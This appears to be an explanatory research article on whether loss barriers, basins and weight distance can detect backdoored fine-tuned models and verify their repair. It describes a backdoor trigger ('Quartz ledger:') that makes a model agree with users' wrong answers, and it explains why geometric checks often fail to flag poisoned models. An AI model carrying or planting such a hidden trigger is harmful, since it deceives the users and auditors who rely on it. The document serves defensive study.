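# Using loss-basin geometry to detect tampering and verify recovery of fine-tuned models

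## What are loss basins, barriers and weight distance?

Loss basins, barriers and weight distance describe how trained neural networks are positioned relative to one another. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Networks with the same architecture, or arrangement of layers, have the same number of weights, so each network is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Weight distance is the distance between two such points. A barrier is a rise in loss, the measure of a network's error, along a path between them. A basin is a region in which straight lines between models cross no barrier. Researchers developed these ideas mainly to understand training, but some have since applied them to security, to check whether someone has tampered with a model and whether a repair has undone the damage.

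### A fine-tuned model comes back from a supplier

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to lower its loss, a measure of how poorly its outputs fit the desired answers. Developers usually train a model first on a large, general collection of data (pretraining) and then on a smaller set for a particular job (fine-tuning). Suppose a publisher has a small pretrained language model that it trusts, the base model, and pays a supplier to fine-tune it to answer geography questions. The supplier sends back new weights, and the publisher tries a few hundred ordinary questions and likes the answers. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) considers a similar situation, in which a practitioner outsources training or downloads a model from a public hub and wants to check the model before adopting it.

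The publisher is worried about poisoning, which means planting unwanted behaviour in a model by corrupting its training data. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built small models that fit the publisher's case. The models were meant to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user, right or wrong. The finished model corrects the user's mistake in ordinary use but repeats it when the phrase comes first.

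The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored model is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on clean data, meaning inputs without the trigger. Khilar's working backdoors have an ASR near 1.00 and leave clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. This is why the publisher's few hundred questions prove little. The model's vocabulary holds about fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) and a trigger can be several tokens long, so nobody is likely to guess it.

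A publisher that finds a backdoor in a model can discard the model or try to repair it. Remediation is any change to a compromised model's weights meant to remove the planted or unwanted behaviour, and a backdoored model that has undergone remediation is called a purified model. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of remediation on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. Some methods fine-tune the model further on a small amount of clean data. Others prune parts of the network that seem to contribute to the backdoor, or reconstruct the likely trigger and train the model to ignore it.

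Unlearning is a related kind of repair that aims to remove the influence of particular training data. The data to unlearn are called the forget set, and the data to keep are called the retain set. The natural standard of success for both backdoor removal and unlearning is a clean reference model, trained without the bad data. The defender often doesn't have such a model, because unlearning methods are supposed to avoid training one from scratch.

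### The straight path and the barrier

Let A and B stand for the weights of two models with the same architecture. The interpolation path between them consists of the models

θ(t) = (1 − t)A + tB, for t from 0 to 1.

The formula mixes the two models weight by weight. If a weight is 3 in A and 5 in B, it is 3.5 at t = 0.25. An experimenter computes the mixed weights, runs the resulting network on a dataset without training it further, and records its loss, L(θ(t)). *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measures error rates at 30 evenly spaced values of t, and *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) uses 16 values.

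Two good endpoints do not guarantee good models in between, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) treats a loss of performance along the line as the general expectation, with models from a common basin as the exception. The barrier puts a number on it. In the version that Frankle and colleagues used, it is the highest value on the path minus the average of the two endpoints:

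barrier above the average = max L(θ(t)) − ½[L(A) + L(B)].

If the endpoints have losses of 0.20 and 0.24, and the loss peaks at 0.90 at the midpoint, the barrier is 0.90 minus the endpoint average of 0.22, or 0.68.

Linear mode connectivity is the absence of a barrier on the straight path ("mode" is an older word for a low point of the loss). Measured losses are noisy, so in practice a barrier counts as absent if its height is below some threshold. Frankle and colleagues counted a rise in error of less than 2% as no barrier. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives the usual threshold as the noise expected from estimating the error on a finite sample. Whether two models count as connected therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of threshold and the amount of test data.

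Two other versions of the barrier are in use. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, compared each mixed model with the loss one would get by drawing a straight line between the endpoint losses:

barrier above the line = max { L(θ(t)) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)] }.

Cheng and Amiri took the worse endpoint as the level to beat, as does *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which applies the idea to language models:

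barrier above the worse endpoint = max L(θ(t)) − max{L(A), L(B)}.

In the worked example, the choice hardly matters. The loss at the midpoint is 0.68 above the average, 0.68 above the line and 0.66 above the worse endpoint. The formulas imply that the average version exceeds the worse-endpoint version by exactly half the gap between the endpoint losses, and that the line version exceeds the worse-endpoint version by at most the whole gap. The three versions therefore give similar values when the endpoint losses are about equal, which is the condition *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) attaches to the average version.

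The three formulas give different results when one endpoint has a much higher loss than the other. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.10 at A to 2.10 at B, the average formula gives a barrier of 1.00 and the other two give zero, although the path has no hump. Entezari and colleagues preferred the line version for this reason.

Security experiments often have unequal endpoints of this kind. Min and colleagues followed the path from a backdoored classifier to a purified one, measuring the backdoor error (1 minus the ASR), which is near 0 for a working backdoor and near 1 after a successful repair. For one network and image collection, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the ASR averaged 99.09% before repair and 1.34% after an idealised repair that used the true trigger. The endpoint errors were therefore about 0.01 and 0.99. The error stayed high along the path until the mixture was more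 than 80% backdoored model. If we take the error at that point as 0.98, it is about 0.78 above the straight line between the endpoints. The peak is about 0.49 above the average of the endpoints and hardly above the worse one. Min and colleagues call this a significant error barrier, but it would not count as one under the worse-endpoint formula. A barrier height is hard to interpret without the formula and the two endpoint values.

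Vlaar and Frankle (2021) use "barrier" more loosely in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* They studied the path from a network's untrained weights to its trained ones, where the loss starts high, and called any rise along the way a barrier. Cheng and Amiri report a mean barrier as well as the maximum. The mean barrier is the average amount by which the loss along the path exceeds the loss at the worse endpoint, so a narrow spike counts for less than a broad plateau of the same height.

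### Landscapes, basins and the choice of data

The loss landscape is the loss on a chosen dataset as a function of all the model's weights. A basin is a region of that landscape where loss stays low along straight lines between models. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* defines it more exactly by requiring that, for most pairs of points in a basin, the points on the line between them are also in the basin, and that loss rises when the line continues past an endpoint and out of the basin. A basin describes a whole set of models, whereas a barrier describes one pair. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights generally have no barrier between them, which is why the idea of a common basin is relevant to the publisher.

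Loss is measured on a chosen dataset, and that choice matters a great deal for backdoors. Suppose the publisher has an honest fine-tune, A, and the supplier's poisoned one, B. Both do well on clean geography questions, and the path between them may be flat. If "Quartz ledger:" and a wrong suggestion are added to every question and the answers are scored against the truth, A still has a low loss but B has a high one. The loss must therefore rise somewhere along the path, even though the weights are the same as before. A publisher who does not know the trigger can measure the clean landscape but not the triggered one.

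Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, fitted a curved path between an ordinary image classifier and one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. The path had no barrier on the standard loss, but it had one on the loss for maliciously altered inputs. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines connectivity between two models with respect to a dataset, then examines whether the models remain connected on altered copies of the data, such as copies with one visual cue removed or scrambled.

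Unlearning always involves at least two loss landscapes, because a successfully unlearned model should have a low loss on the retain set and a high loss on the forget set. Cheng and Amiri therefore reverse the definition of a barrier for the forget set. There, a barrier is a sudden drop in loss along the path between two unlearned models, which means the forgotten material comes back on that part of the path.

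### Curved paths

Straight lines are a demanding standard. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. In the middle of the straight path the test error of one network rose to 90%, which is what guessing would give on a task with ten classes. They then looked for a curve around the obstacle, for example a quadratic Bezier curve:

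φ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B.

Here C is a third set of weights that determines the bend. To find it, the experimenters picked a random t, computed the loss at that point on the curve, adjusted C slightly to lower that loss, and repeated until the curve stopped changing. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished curves. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same result by moving a chain of intermediate models step by step towards lower loss. They concluded that good solutions seem to form one connected region of weight space rather than separate valleys.

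If some low-loss curve joins almost any two good models, the publisher cannot use the existence of a curve to tell a clean model from a poisoned one. A curve also depends on the data used to fit it, as Lubana and colleagues point out. A straight path requires no fitting, which is a good reason to define basins by straight lines.

### Weight distance and weight symmetry

Weight distance is the Euclidean (L2) norm of the difference between two models' weights. With a₁, a₂ and so on for the weights of A, and b₁, b₂ for those of B,

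‖A − B‖ = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …].

Weight distance is by far the easiest of the measurements to make, since it doesn't require data or running a model that might be dangerous. The publisher can subtract the base model's weights from the supplier's to get exactly what the fine-tuning changed, and Khilar starts from this difference, one weight matrix at a time. The total length of the difference is a much cruder summary, partly because it has no natural scale. Two of the networks that Garipov and colleagues connected were 50 units apart, a figure that is meaningful only when compared with other distances for the same architecture.

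Weight distance also leaves out direction. Kiss and colleagues measured the distance between two trained image classifiers, then moved the first one the same distance in a random direction. Its accuracy varied very little along the way. When they moved it five times as far, accuracy held steady for a short stretch and then fell sharply. A large displacement can therefore be harmless, and a smaller one in a well-chosen direction can install a new behaviour. Vlaar and Frankle found that the distance between a network's initial and trained weights was not a reliable guide to whether the loss rose on the line between them, so measuring distance does not replace measuring the barrier.

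Two models can behave identically even when a barrier or a long distance separates them, because some changes to a model's weights, called weight symmetries, leave its function unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant also preserves the outputs in many networks. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ returns the input unchanged with weights (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), but at their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), it multiplies the input by about 3. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that for some kinds of network such rescaling can make the barrier between two equivalent solutions arbitrarily large. Reordering can also help a defender remove barriers.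 *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives methods for matching the neurons of separately trained networks, after which some large networks interpolate with no barrier, although barriers have remained between narrow ones.

### Two problems and three candidate tests

The publisher may face either of two problems, and they start from different information.

In detection, the defender has a base model and a suspect model, and doesn't know whether the suspect has been tampered with. Because the trigger is also unknown, the defender can only measure the loss landscape on clean data. Honest fine-tuning also moves the weights, so the defender must compare the suspect's movement with what an honest supplier's fine-tuning would have caused. Khilar therefore gives the auditor a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model for calibration. Zhao and colleagues consider a user with less information, who downloads a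 pretrained model that may contain a backdoor and has a small amount of trusted data but no trusted base model.

In recovery, the defender has a compromised model, a repaired one and sometimes a clean reference model. The defender knows the original was compromised and needs to find out whether the repair removed the unwanted behaviour or only suppressed it. The defender may also know more than when detecting tampering, since someone who has seen a backdoor triggered may have examples of the trigger, and someone who has carried out unlearning normally has the forget set. With such examples, the defender can measure the loss landscape on data that reveals the unwanted behaviour.

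Three geometric tests are candidates for both problems. Each would have to show something different in the two cases.

| Test | What it would have to show in detection | What it would have to show in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Shared basin | Honest fine-tunes of the base model lie in one basin on clean data, and poisoned ones lie outside it | The repaired model has left the compromised model's basin on triggered or forget-set data and, if a clean reference exists, has joined that model's basin |
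| Barrier on the straight path | The path from base to suspect has a height or shape that honest fine-tunes do not produce | A barrier between compromised and repaired model goes with lasting removal, and a missing barrier with damage that remains |
| Weight distance | The suspect lies farther from the base than honest training for the same task would take it | Repaired models that moved farther from the compromised one are those in which the behaviour stays gone |

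Testing whether any of these hold requires ground truth that does not rely on geometry. For detection, researchers plant backdoors themselves, so they know which models are poisoned. For recovery, a low attack success rate (ASR) is not enough, because a repaired model may pass that check and still retain traces of the backdoor. Researchers therefore usually run a relearning test, in which they briefly train the repaired model further to see whether the removed behaviour returns quickly. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) judges unlearned models this way, using a model retrained from scratch without the forget set as the standard. It reports that both weight distance and linear mode connectivity between the original and unlearned models predict how well the unlearning holds up.

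## Do models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a basin?

Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) usually share a basin, though this is an experimental finding and has not been proven. The publisher needs to know how reliable the pattern is, because a barrier is suspicious only if honest fine-tuning would not have produced one.

### When two training runs become connected

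Frankle and colleagues asked how much training two networks must share before they end up linearly connected. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and finished training both copies on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. Then they measured the error along the straight path between the finished copies.

With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights. This was enough to avoid a barrier for the smallest network, which classified handwritten digits. For the others, the error on the path rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier shrank as k grew and vanished early in training. ResNet-20, a small classifier, needed 2,000 of its 63,000 steps, or about 3%. The larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, needed about 20%.

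Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two of the networks, giving every copy a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the result depended on how far the network had developed before the split.

A pretrained model has usually had far more training than this. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) applies the argument to language models, whose fine-tuned versions share a long training history and differ only in the last update. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two settings in which linear connectivity is common: networks that share early training and networks whose neurons have been matched. But Frankle and colleagues kept training their copies on the same task and data, while fine-tuning usually changes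 both.

### Pretrained and random starts

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* tests this directly by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on four image collections, using 50,000 training images from each. One collection, CheXpert, contains chest x-rays labelled for five conditions. The other three, from DomainNet, show the same 345 kinds of object as photographs ("real"), clip art and quick hand drawings. For comparison, the paper also trains the same architecture on each collection from random weights.

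Pairs of fine-tuned models had no barrier between them, and some mixtures of the two did slightly better than either model. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, which were only slightly smaller when both models started from the same random weights. On the x-rays, there was even a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints of a single run from random weights, but none within a fine-tuning run.

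The weight distances mostly follow the same pattern:

| Target data | Between two fine-tuned models | From base to fine-tuned model | Between two models trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest x-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

On the DomainNet collections, models trained from random weights ended up about four times as far apart as fine-tuned models. On the x-rays, they were only 28% farther apart but still had a barrier between them.

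The distances also suggest that honest fine-tunes on the same data move partly in the same direction. If two clip-art models had each moved 157 units from the base in unrelated directions, they would be about 157 × √2 = 222 units apart, but they were only 178 apart.

The paper also puts numbers on its definition of a basin. Let S be a convex set of weights, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and let μ be the average loss over S. S is an (ε, δ)-basin if:

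- the loss at points in S differs from μ by at most ε on average;
- the average loss is at least μ + 2ε after one goes to the edge of S and takes a random step of typical length δ;
- the average loss is also at least μ + 2ε if one continues outwards along the same line, by a distance on the scale of δ.

The experimenters estimated these values by extending the line through two fine-tuned models beyond both ends, with test error as the loss. For the real photographs, they found μ = 0.2111, ε = 0.0038 and δ = 49.14. Inside the basin, the error was about 21.1% and typically varied by less than 0.4 percentage points. Outside it, the error was higher by at least 0.76 points on average. The fine-tuned models lay close to the edge. Since the definition limits only the average deviation, such a basin could still contain a narrow spike in loss.

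The result most relevant to tampering comes from models fine-tuned on different DomainNet collections. The collections have the same 345 classes, so the experimenters could interpolate between, for example, a model trained on quick drawings and one trained on photographs, and test the mixtures on clip art. Accuracy rose in the middle of the path, and they concluded that the fine-tuned models from all three collections were in one basin. Replacing every training image with one in another style changes the data much more than most poisoning attacks do, and it did not move the model out of the basin.

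These paths all joined two fine-tuned models. The publisher has one fine-tuned model and the base, which are harder to compare. In these experiments, fine-tuning began with a random output layer, so the base could not do the new task and its loss on that task would be high. The paper's statement that a fine-tuned model "stays in the same basin" is therefore somewhat stronger than the curves support. The publisher would need data on which both the base and the suspect model do well, or an untampered fine-tuned model to compare with the suspect.

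### Language models

Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 Large, one on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. They then interpolated between the two models' weights, generated short texts with the resulting mixtures, and measured the texts' perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts a text better. Perplexity and a grammar score stayed stable along the whole path, so there was no barrier between the two models even though they were trained towards opposite behaviours. The tone of the texts changed smoothly from negative to positive.

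As a control, Rofin and colleagues interpolated between two small language models with the same architecture but separate pretraining. The mixtures failed at basic language modelling. Their explanation for the difference is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Close to the base weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately linear in its weights:

h(θ) ≈ h(θ₀) + Dh(θ₀)(θ − θ₀),

where Dh(θ₀) describes how the output responds to small changes in each weight. To the extent that this holds, mixing the weights of two models has the same effect as mixing their outputs, which rarely does harm. The experiment was a gentle test, though. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.000001, the lowest of the three values they tried, and training lasted 1,000 steps.

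Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, varied the training much more. They fine-tuned pairs of T5 models, mostly on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on reading comprehension, and tested 24 mixtures of each pair. The two models in each pair differed in one respect, such as the order of the data, the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per step) or the number of steps. When all the weights were free to change, the pairs were well connected in every case, including after 50,000 steps. Two models trained on separate halves of the same dataset were also connected, so the connection did not depend on memorising the same examples.

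Qin and colleagues also retrained a language model, RoBERTa, from scratch and fine-tuned pairs of models from checkpoints saved during training. For checkpoints from step 6,250 onwards, performance did not drop along the path between the two fine-tuned models. They estimate that 6,250 steps took about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT, an earlier language model. As with the image classifiers, the shared basin appeared early in training.

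The evidence on larger models is less direct. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* mixes language models that answer briefly (Instruct) with ones that reason at length first (Thinking). In a pair with 4 billion weights each, Instruct averaged 78.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and Thinking averaged 88.2%. Mixtures with 30%, 50% and 70% Thinking scored 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9%. In a pair with 7 billion weights each, Instruct scored 34.6% and Thinking 67.3%, while the same mixtures scored 52.0%, 57.6% and 66.2%. The second pair resembles the publisher's case, because DeepSeek made the Thinking model by fine-tuning the other one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

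Neither path has a dip in average accuracy, but each pair has only three mixtures, and benchmark accuracy is a coarse substitute for loss. The paper also infers linear mode connectivity from the 4-billion pair's weights, which have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. This is weak evidence because, for two weight vectors of equal length, a similarity above 0.99 still allows a distance of up to √(2 × 0.01), or about 14%, of that length, and it doesn't show what the change does.

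*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures loss barriers on independently trained public vision and language models. It studies how to align those models, so it has little bearing on models fine-tuned from one base model.

### Where the pattern breaks

Qin and colleagues found one clear exception with adapters, which are small new modules that a developer inserts into a pretrained model and trains while leaving the original weights alone. Performance dropped sharply between two sets of adapters that started from different random values, but the drop was negligible when they had the same starting values and a different data order. Qin and colleagues suggest that more trainable weights may improve connectivity, since the adapters had only 2.38% as many as full fine-tuning.

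The starting values are another likely cause. Full fine-tuning began from the same pretrained weights plus a little noise, whereas these adapters shared no starting values, much like networks trained from scratch. A barrier could therefore appear even when an honest supplier returns adapters.

Long training may also stop models from sharing a basin. Qin and colleagues found that the distance between two models kept growing during training, and that connectivity between adapters sometimes worsened. They suggest that a pair can eventually drift across the edge of a basin, though their fully fine-tuned models had not done so after 50,000 steps.

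The effect of fine-tuning on different data depends on how much the data differ. Between models trained on two datasets for the same task, performance on each dataset changed almost steadily along the path, with no dip in the middle. Between models trained for different tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another and classifying film reviews by sentiment, each endpoint performed close to chance on the other's task. Qin and colleagues call these models disconnected. Under the worse-endpoint formula, a path that only declines to a bad endpoint has no barrier, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. Researchers have also found text classifiers that fell into separate basins despite being fine-tuned from one checkpoint for the same task.

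CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is a useful case because its base version, known as the zero-shot model, can classify images before any fine-tuning, so both the base and fine-tuned models can do the task. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that some mixtures of their weights are at least as accurate as both models, on ImageNet and on five related collections with different kinds of image. *Model Stock* (2024) suggests this happens because fine-tuned models typically lie at the edge of a flat low-loss region, and mixing in the base weights moves them towards its centre.

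Interpolation does not always improve accuracy. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) tested the paths from a zero-shot CLIP model to nine models fine-tuned from it on ImageNet, measuring accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. Accuracy peaked along some paths. On others, no mixture beat the zero-shot model, which Abdollahpoorrostam calls a failure mode. All nine models had the same base and fine-tuning dataset, so failure can occur without poisoned data. An earlier study by Abdollahpoorrostam and two colleagues examined the learning rate and data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) as conditions for success.

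In a failure mode, accuracy may simply decline from the base to the fine-tuned model, which is not a barrier in the usual sense. Abdollahpoorrostam's definition counts a steady increase in loss as a barrier because it measures the rise from the zero-shot end alone. In some of the failures, performance did collapse, and Abdollahpoorrostam traced the collapse to particular layers. Setting a random half of the weights in those layers to zero before interpolating prevented the collapse in two models.

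### Small peaks near the endpoints

Kiss and colleagues describe another irregularity, which they call BUMP, in networks trained from different random starts. They trained 100 ResNet-20 classifiers at each of several widths, formed 50 pairs, and reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other. Accuracy rose slightly near each endpoint, then fell towards the middle. For the widest networks in the main comparison, a mixture of 90% one network and 10% the other was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer endpoint. Without the reordering, the same mixture was 0.07 points less accurate.

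The gain appeared only when moving towards another trained network, not in a random direction. When Kiss and colleagues damaged the networks by deleting 95% of their weights, average accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, but the gain near the endpoints rose to about 1.5 points.

These experiments show that an interpolation curve between two honestly trained models need not be flat or have a single hump in the middle, so an auditor who treated every small irregularity as a sign of tampering would raise false alarms. The experiments do not show how often fine-tunes share a basin, because none of the networks was fine-tuned from a common base.

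### An observation restated as a theorem

The appendix to *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* presents the earlier findings on image classifiers as a theorem. It states that two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, possibly on different tasks or with different training settings, stay in the same basin as the pretrained model. The paper derives the corollary that any two such models are linearly connected.

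The original paper contains no such theorem. It reports experiments with one architecture on four image datasets. The restated version sets no limit on the learning rate, the length of training or the data, so one pair of fine-tuned models with a loss barrier between them would refute the corollary.

The proof of the corollary also has a gap. It describes a basin as a connected region of low loss, then assumes that the region is approximately convex near the models. Connectedness guarantees only that some low-loss path joins the two models, and that path may be curved. In a horseshoe-shaped valley, for example, a path along the valley floor joins the two tips, but the straight line between them crosses high ground. Convexity means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, so the proof assumes nearly what it is supposed to show.

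A weaker statement can be proved. Suppose that the loss never curves downwards along the path more sharply than some constant β, measured per unit of distance squared. Then

barrier above the line ≤ β‖A − B‖² / 8.

Halving the distance between the models cuts this limit to a quarter. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the success of merging to the short distances between models with a common base. But the limit is useful only if β is known, and β depends on the network and on the data used to measure the loss. Also, although a short distance can rule out a high barrier, a long distance does not imply one. *Task Vector Descent* notes that none of this guarantees that arbitrary fine-tuned models can be merged safely.

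### Why a shared basin does not clear a model

This test is useful to the publisher only if honest and poisoned models give different results, and there is good reason to expect that they usually don't. A backdoored model is meant to do well on clean data, and its training may differ from honest training in only a small fraction of the examples. Even fine-tunes on photographs and drawings stayed in one basin, as did fine-tunes on positive and negative reviews. An attacker can also keep the weights close to the base by choosing a low learning rate and a short training run.

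Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of supplied models are poisoned, and that 98% of honest models and 95% of poisoned ones share the base model's basin on clean data. If the publisher finds that its model shares the basin, the probability of poisoning falls only from 1% to 0.97%, because the ratio of the two rates is close to one. If the model lies outside the basin, the probability rises to about 2.5%, so more than 97% of the models flagged this way would be honest.

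A model outside the basin still needs an explanation. The supplier may have trained it with a high learning rate or for a long time, reordered its neurons, or started from a different base model. Basin membership is much better suited to checking the last possibility, because fine-tunes of one base usually interpolate well, while separately pretrained networks usually interpolate very badly. The test can therefore support a supplier's claim about where a model came from, but a poisoned fine-tune of the right base would also pass.

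These limits apply to the ordinary loss on clean data. Other measurements, such as the "safety basins" researchers have mapped by testing how a language model responds to harmful requests, need separate evidence. So do finer features of the path, which might differ between poisoned and unpoisoned models even when both lie in the same basin.

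## What does a barrier reveal about how two models work?

A barrier on the straight path between two models is evidence that they work differently, unless weight symmetries explain it. The lack of a barrier is much weaker evidence that they work alike.

### Planting a cue

Lubana and colleagues asked whether low-loss paths join models that solve the same task in different ways. An image classifier might recognise a boat by its shape or by the water behind it. If every boat in the test photographs is on water, accuracy alone cannot show which method a model uses. Researchers can find out by changing the background, which lowers accuracy only for a model that relies on water.

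Their definition of mechanistic similarity generalises this test. They treat each input as the product of independent factors, such as shape and background. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. The definition therefore concerns behaviour rather than internal computation, and it depends on which interventions the experimenter includes. Two models that differ only in their response to "Quartz ledger:" would count as similar unless one of the interventions involved that phrase.

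Lubana and colleagues added cues to standard image collections to control what the models relied on. In CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, they added a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position showed the class. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the box's colour and position encoded the two digits of the class number. In a third collection, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing that always came from the matching class. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the answer, so those trained with enough cues relied on them.

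The experimenters then tested each model on images with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a random photograph. A random cue should not affect a model that relies on the photograph, but a random photograph should reduce it to guessing. The reverse holds for a model that relies on the cue.

### Straight and curved paths

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 classifiers with and without the cue, then compared several paths between them. They tested the straight path before and after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's activations as closely as possible. They also fitted quadratic curves, some on images with the cue and others on images without it.

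The straight paths had barriers, and reordering the neurons did not remove them. The quadratic curves avoided the barriers on the data used to fit the curves. But the models along these curves responded differently to random cues and random photographs, so a model can change its method along a path while its loss on the fitting data stays low. Lubana and colleagues also use earlier theorems to show that a large enough network always has some continuous low-loss path between two such models.

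Low-loss curves can also connect language models that were trained differently. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which use different rules to update the weights and left visibly different statistical patterns in the weight matrices. Straight interpolation between models met a substantial loss barrier, but low-loss curves connected them, whether they were trained with the same optimizer or different ones.

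### Which way the inference runs

Lubana and colleagues put their claim about straight paths as a conjecture:

barrier that remains after removing symmetries ⇒ different mechanisms.

This is equivalent to saying that two models with the same mechanisms have no barrier between them once symmetries are removed. It does not imply that two models with no barrier between them have the same mechanisms.

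The support for the conjecture is mainly experimental, but the paper's appendix also offers a proof for simple networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with several predictive features. The theorem is that such networks cannot be linearly connected if they rely on features of different complexity. According to the proof, if a straight path between two of these networks has zero loss throughout, the same neurons must be active in both for every input. But features of different complexity activate neurons with different frequencies, so no reordering of the neurons can make the two networks match.

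The theorem shows that different mechanisms imply a barrier. This is the converse of the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms, although the paper presents it as verifying the conjecture in the simple setting. The appendix's evidence for the conjecture itself is an experiment in which models relying on the same feature could be joined by a straight low-loss path, in one case only after reordering.

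The condition about symmetries is also hard to meet. Rescaling alone can put a barrier between two copies of the same function. Lubana and colleagues argue that only reordering matters in practice, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce artificially rescaled copies. Their argument is less convincing for transformers, the architecture of most language models, because transformers have many more symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus, Cabodi and colleagues found straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models after allowing for symmetries beyond reordering.

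*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* extends this to larger models. Its method converts both models to equivalent versions, for example by rotating the coordinates in which the layers exchange information, and chooses the versions that give the lowest loss along the path between them. The barrier fell almost to zero for language models with 160 million weights, but small barriers remained for models with billions. An auditor who had only reordered the neurons might have attributed a much larger barrier to differences in how the models work.

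The barrier also depends on network width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that merged models perform steadily better as the networks get wider, and eventually match the originals without any reordering of neurons. The same difference in training could therefore produce a barrier between narrow networks but not between wide ones.

### What a missing barrier leaves open

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that models with different mechanisms can sometimes be linearly connected, and they give a linear model as an example. To illustrate, suppose the correct answer y is either 1 or −1, and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal y throughout the dataset. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With weights (1, 0) it uses only x₁, and with weights (0, 1) it uses only x₂. Every model on the straight line between them has weights (1 − t, t), with t between 0 and 1, and outputs y, so the loss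 is zero along the whole path. Randomising x₂ would not affect the first model, but the second would do no better than guessing.

Lubana and colleagues consider such exceptions mainly theoretical. They argue that when two features are equally easy to learn, training usually picks up both, so it rarely yields two models that each rely on only one. This argument doesn't apply to backdoors, because an attacker plants them deliberately. An untampered model and a backdoored one may use the same features on clean data, in which case there would be no difference for a barrier to reflect.

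There is also a general reason why a flat path on one dataset says little about other inputs. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, study convex regions of weight space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. The simplest kind is easy to construct. Let h be the list of numbers entering a layer for a given input, and let W be the layer's weights, so that the layer computes Wh. Choose a change A such that Ah = 0 for every h that the dataset produces. Then

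(W + A)h = Wh + Ah = Wh,

and the outputs on that dataset are unchanged, however large A is. But an input outside the dataset, such as one with a trigger, may produce a list h′ for which Ah′ is not zero. Its output can then change, even though the straight path between the two models is perfectly flat on the original data.

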